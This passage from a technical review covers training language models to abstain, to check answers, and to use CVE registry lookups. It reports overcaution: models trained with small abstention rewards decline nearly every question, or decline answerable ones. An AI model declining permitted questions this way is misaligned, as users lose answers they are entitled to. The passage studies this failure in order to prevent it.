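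For *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li asked Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to give the components, score and severity of 2,000 flaws from their descriptions. Before any training on the task, the model's score matched its own components in only 3.4% of cases. The researchers compared these answers with values calculated from the components:

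| Method | Severity correct | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, as written | 20.8% | 1.58 |
| Untuned model, calculated | 43.5% | 2.08 |
| Word counts, calculated | 65.3% | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned model, calculated | 69.6% | 0.87 |

Calculating severity and score from the untuned model's ratings of the eight components doubled its accuracy on severity but made its scores worse. This could happen because the model had written the severity and the score separately, and the two agreed only 37.0% of the time. Its severity labels were especially bad, as it called 62.4% of the flaws critical when only 13.3% were. Its written scores were closer to the truth than the calculated ones because it rated all eight components correctly for just 2.4% of the flaws. Even the improved severity accuracy is poor, given that calling every flaw "medium" would have been right 47.5% of the time.

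The larger gain came from learning to rate the components. Dixit, Dong and Li fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 flaws from earlier years, which took 2.5 hours on one Apple chip. Its scores then matched its components 99.8% of the time, so the formula had almost no scores left to correct. A simple statistical model based on weighted word counts did nearly as well. The researchers didn't test preference tuning, so the study doesn't show whether that would have done better.

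Neither training nor calculation can recover information that is missing from the description. The official score for CVE-2024-0008 is 8.8 because an attack needs some action by a user. The description doesn't mention a user, and the fine-tuned model gave the flaw a score of 9.8. On the full test set, only 48.7% of the flaws the model rated critical were critical. A security team should therefore label such scores as estimates. It could also send a flaw to an analyst when the language model and the word-count model disagree.

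A program can also calculate growth rates and profit margins. Li and Liu's model still got most of these calculations wrong after training on them, but a program would get them all right if the model passed it the correct amounts.

### Rewarding a model for declining

If the model can neither find nor calculate the value, it should decline to give it. Preference pairs with "I don't know" as the chosen answer can teach this, but recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each question, and a grader scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the average for that question. A common rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

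This rule can teach a model to abstain all the time. Suppose it answers a hard question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average score is −0.875 and the abstention scores above it, so training makes abstention more likely. Groups of answers containing only errors and abstentions are common early in training. Once the model always abstains, all its answers score the same, so training has no signal to undo the change. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap".

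A tiny reward for abstaining can make a model decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned 0, the model declined 1.7% of the questions and got 49.3% right. When abstaining earned 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got none right.

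Supervised training on 5,000 example searches before the reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. But with no reward for abstaining, the resulting model still gave wrong answers to about 44% of the questions, even though it could search. To reduce these errors, the researchers made the reward depend on how often an earlier version of the model had answered the question correctly:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

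Here p is the earlier success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is about 0.21 on a question with a 30% success rate and 0.45 on one that the model never got right. The method also lowers the reward if the model starts to abstain more often than expected. With γ at this value, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 28%, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

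KARL adjusts the reward during training instead. If at least one answer in a group is correct, correct answers score 1, and wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simpler rule that rewards only correct answers, which keeps the model from abstaining too soon.

Gao and colleagues trained two models on 19,200 general questions and tested them on other datasets, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For comparison, they also trained the models with DPO, on pairs built by sampling the model repeatedly, and with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The BioASQ results were:

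| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 43.2% | 21.8% | 35.0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 35.3% | 7.0% | 57.7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed rewards | 25.2% | 67.8% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 43.0% | 35.2% | 21.8% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 43.3% | 27.6% | 29.1% | 40% |
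| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed rewards | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% | 14% |

KARL reduced wrong answers in both models without a meaningful loss of correct ones. It also reduced wrong answers on the other two unseen datasets. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, wrong answers fell from 33.3% to 17.4% for Qwen and from 27.1% to 8.6% for Llama, although Llama's correct answers also fell by 3.7 percentage points. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen's error rate hardly changed.

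DPO did badly here, especially with Qwen. It cut Qwen's wrong answers from 44.5% to 31.9% on new questions from the training dataset, but raised them by 23 percentage points on BioASQ. These results cover only one way of building DPO pairs, fixed before training began, so they don't show how DPO performs in general. They are consistent with Chaduvula and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO often makes models less factual.

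KARL may still be too willing to guess for some professional uses. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, and seven of them are attempts to answer it. For the eighth, attempting an answer earns a higher average reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above about 20%. Under the fixed rewards, the chance has to be above 50%. Both thresholds are far too low for a question about a drug dose. This simplified calculation helps explain why KARL kept more correct answers but also left more wrong ones.

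### Questions that have no answer

No model can answer a question that lacks necessary information. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline such questions and name what is missing. One example asks for x² + y but gives no information about y. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 if it correctly identified the missing information.

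On two unseen datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1% (Abstain-QA) and from 82.3% to 91.4% (SelfAware). The share of answerable questions it declined in Abstain-QA also rose, from 15.3% to 16.8%. A penalty for declining answerable questions helped limit this side effect. On the researchers' own test, the model declined 20.4% of answerable questions with the penalty and 36.2% without it.

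The same penalty makes the method unsuitable for facts the model has forgotten. On an answerable question, the model lost 1 point for saying "I don't know" but received no penalty for a wrong answer, so the reward encouraged guessing. A security team could use the method to make a model ask for a missing advisory, but it is unlikely to stop the model from making up a CVE number when the real one is in the registry.

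Questions about invented names also have no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. Individual models treated between 0.5% and 92% of the species as real, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest rate.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can reduce this fault. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel replaced some general training examples with answers that acknowledge uncertainty about invented terms. They made 400 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B, half of them controls. Their main measure, taken from *HypoTermQA* (2024), was the share of questions about invented terms that the model answered without accepting the term as real. The median gain ranged from 1.36% to 26.46%, depending on the comparison.

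The benefit for real facts was small. FactScore rose by 0.52–0.61%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell by about 0.3%. The training therefore seems to help a model recognise invented terms more than it improves the accuracy of its other statements. A registry query is a better test for CVE numbers.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

The developer can also let the model answer every question and use separate software to withhold doubtful answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They first trained models only to answer correctly. They then fitted a small classifier, called a probe, that uses a model's internal state to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the system gives no answer.

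One experiment compared the probe-based system with three kinds of abstention training, using closed-book questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The threshold was set so that both systems in each comparison answered the same share of questions. The probe-based system's error rate on answered questions was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with fixed rewards, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with the other two methods.

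The probe-based system's advantage over fixed rewards came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the average gap was 5 points. On the other two models, the system did slightly worse than fixed rewards. The researchers didn't test KARL or DPO, so the study doesn't show which method is best overall.

Abstention training was no better at choosing which answers to withhold than a strong confidence estimate applied to the original models. Of the answers withheld using the confidence estimate, 84.6% would have been wrong, and the figure was 84.3% for the questions that models trained with fixed rewards declined. Those models made fewer errors mainly because the training had also improved their answers.

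The probe's practical advantage is that developers can control how often the model answers by moving a threshold at any time. A team could require more confidence for a version number than for a general explanation. Retraining with different rewards for abstaining gave less control, changing the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. However, the probe needs answers labelled as right or wrong, and the developer has to refit it after each round of training.

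When a source document is available, a separate model can check the answer against it. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to justify the decision. The training used ORPO, the variant of preference tuning that includes supervised fine-tuning. The chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

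The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, tuning raised balanced accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.0%. Across all 11 datasets in the benchmark, it rose from 73.8% to 75.7%. A developer could therefore start with the untuned model.

A checker with 75.7% accuracy produces many false alarms if most claims are correct. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, it would catch about 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 231 of the other 950. For a version number or a dose, a program that searches the source for the exact value takes less compute and is more reliable, although it can't check whether the value belongs to the right product or drug.

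### A worked choice for a security team

Suppose a security team runs a 4-billion-parameter model on its own server, with a local copy of the CVE registry and vendors' advisories. It could divide the work like this:

| Detail | Main method | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number of a named flaw | Registry lookup | Decline |
| Weakness type | Registry lookup by CVE number | Give a fine-tuned model's estimate, labelled as such |
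| Severity | Registry lookup, or calculation from predicted components | Send to an analyst |
| Affected and fixed versions | Copying from the advisory, with a program to check the values | Decline |
| Conditions, such as "only if remote access is enabled" | Preference tuning on pairs that differ in one detail | Send to an analyst |
| General explanation without a document | The model's own answer, if confidence is high enough | Decline |

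The software should insert the CVE number from the registry record, so that the model never has to write the digits. If the search finds several possible flaws, the user should choose one. When a question already contains a CVE number, the software should look up the record by that number instead of searching by description. *CortexCTI* (2026), a system for security analysts, likewise follows the registry's link from a CVE number to its official weakness type.

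The same query also protects against invented CVE numbers. If a user asks for an advisory on CVE-2014-1150, one of the numbers that MITRE deliberately left unissued, the query finds no record. The software can then tell the user that there is no record, without involving the model.

Preference tuning is most useful for the conditions, because the right wording is in the advisory but a program can't easily check whether the model has understood it. If the model often copies the wrong version number in tests, the team can add pairs for that error too. The team should leave out pairs that ask for CVE numbers from memory, since the model no longer has to supply them.
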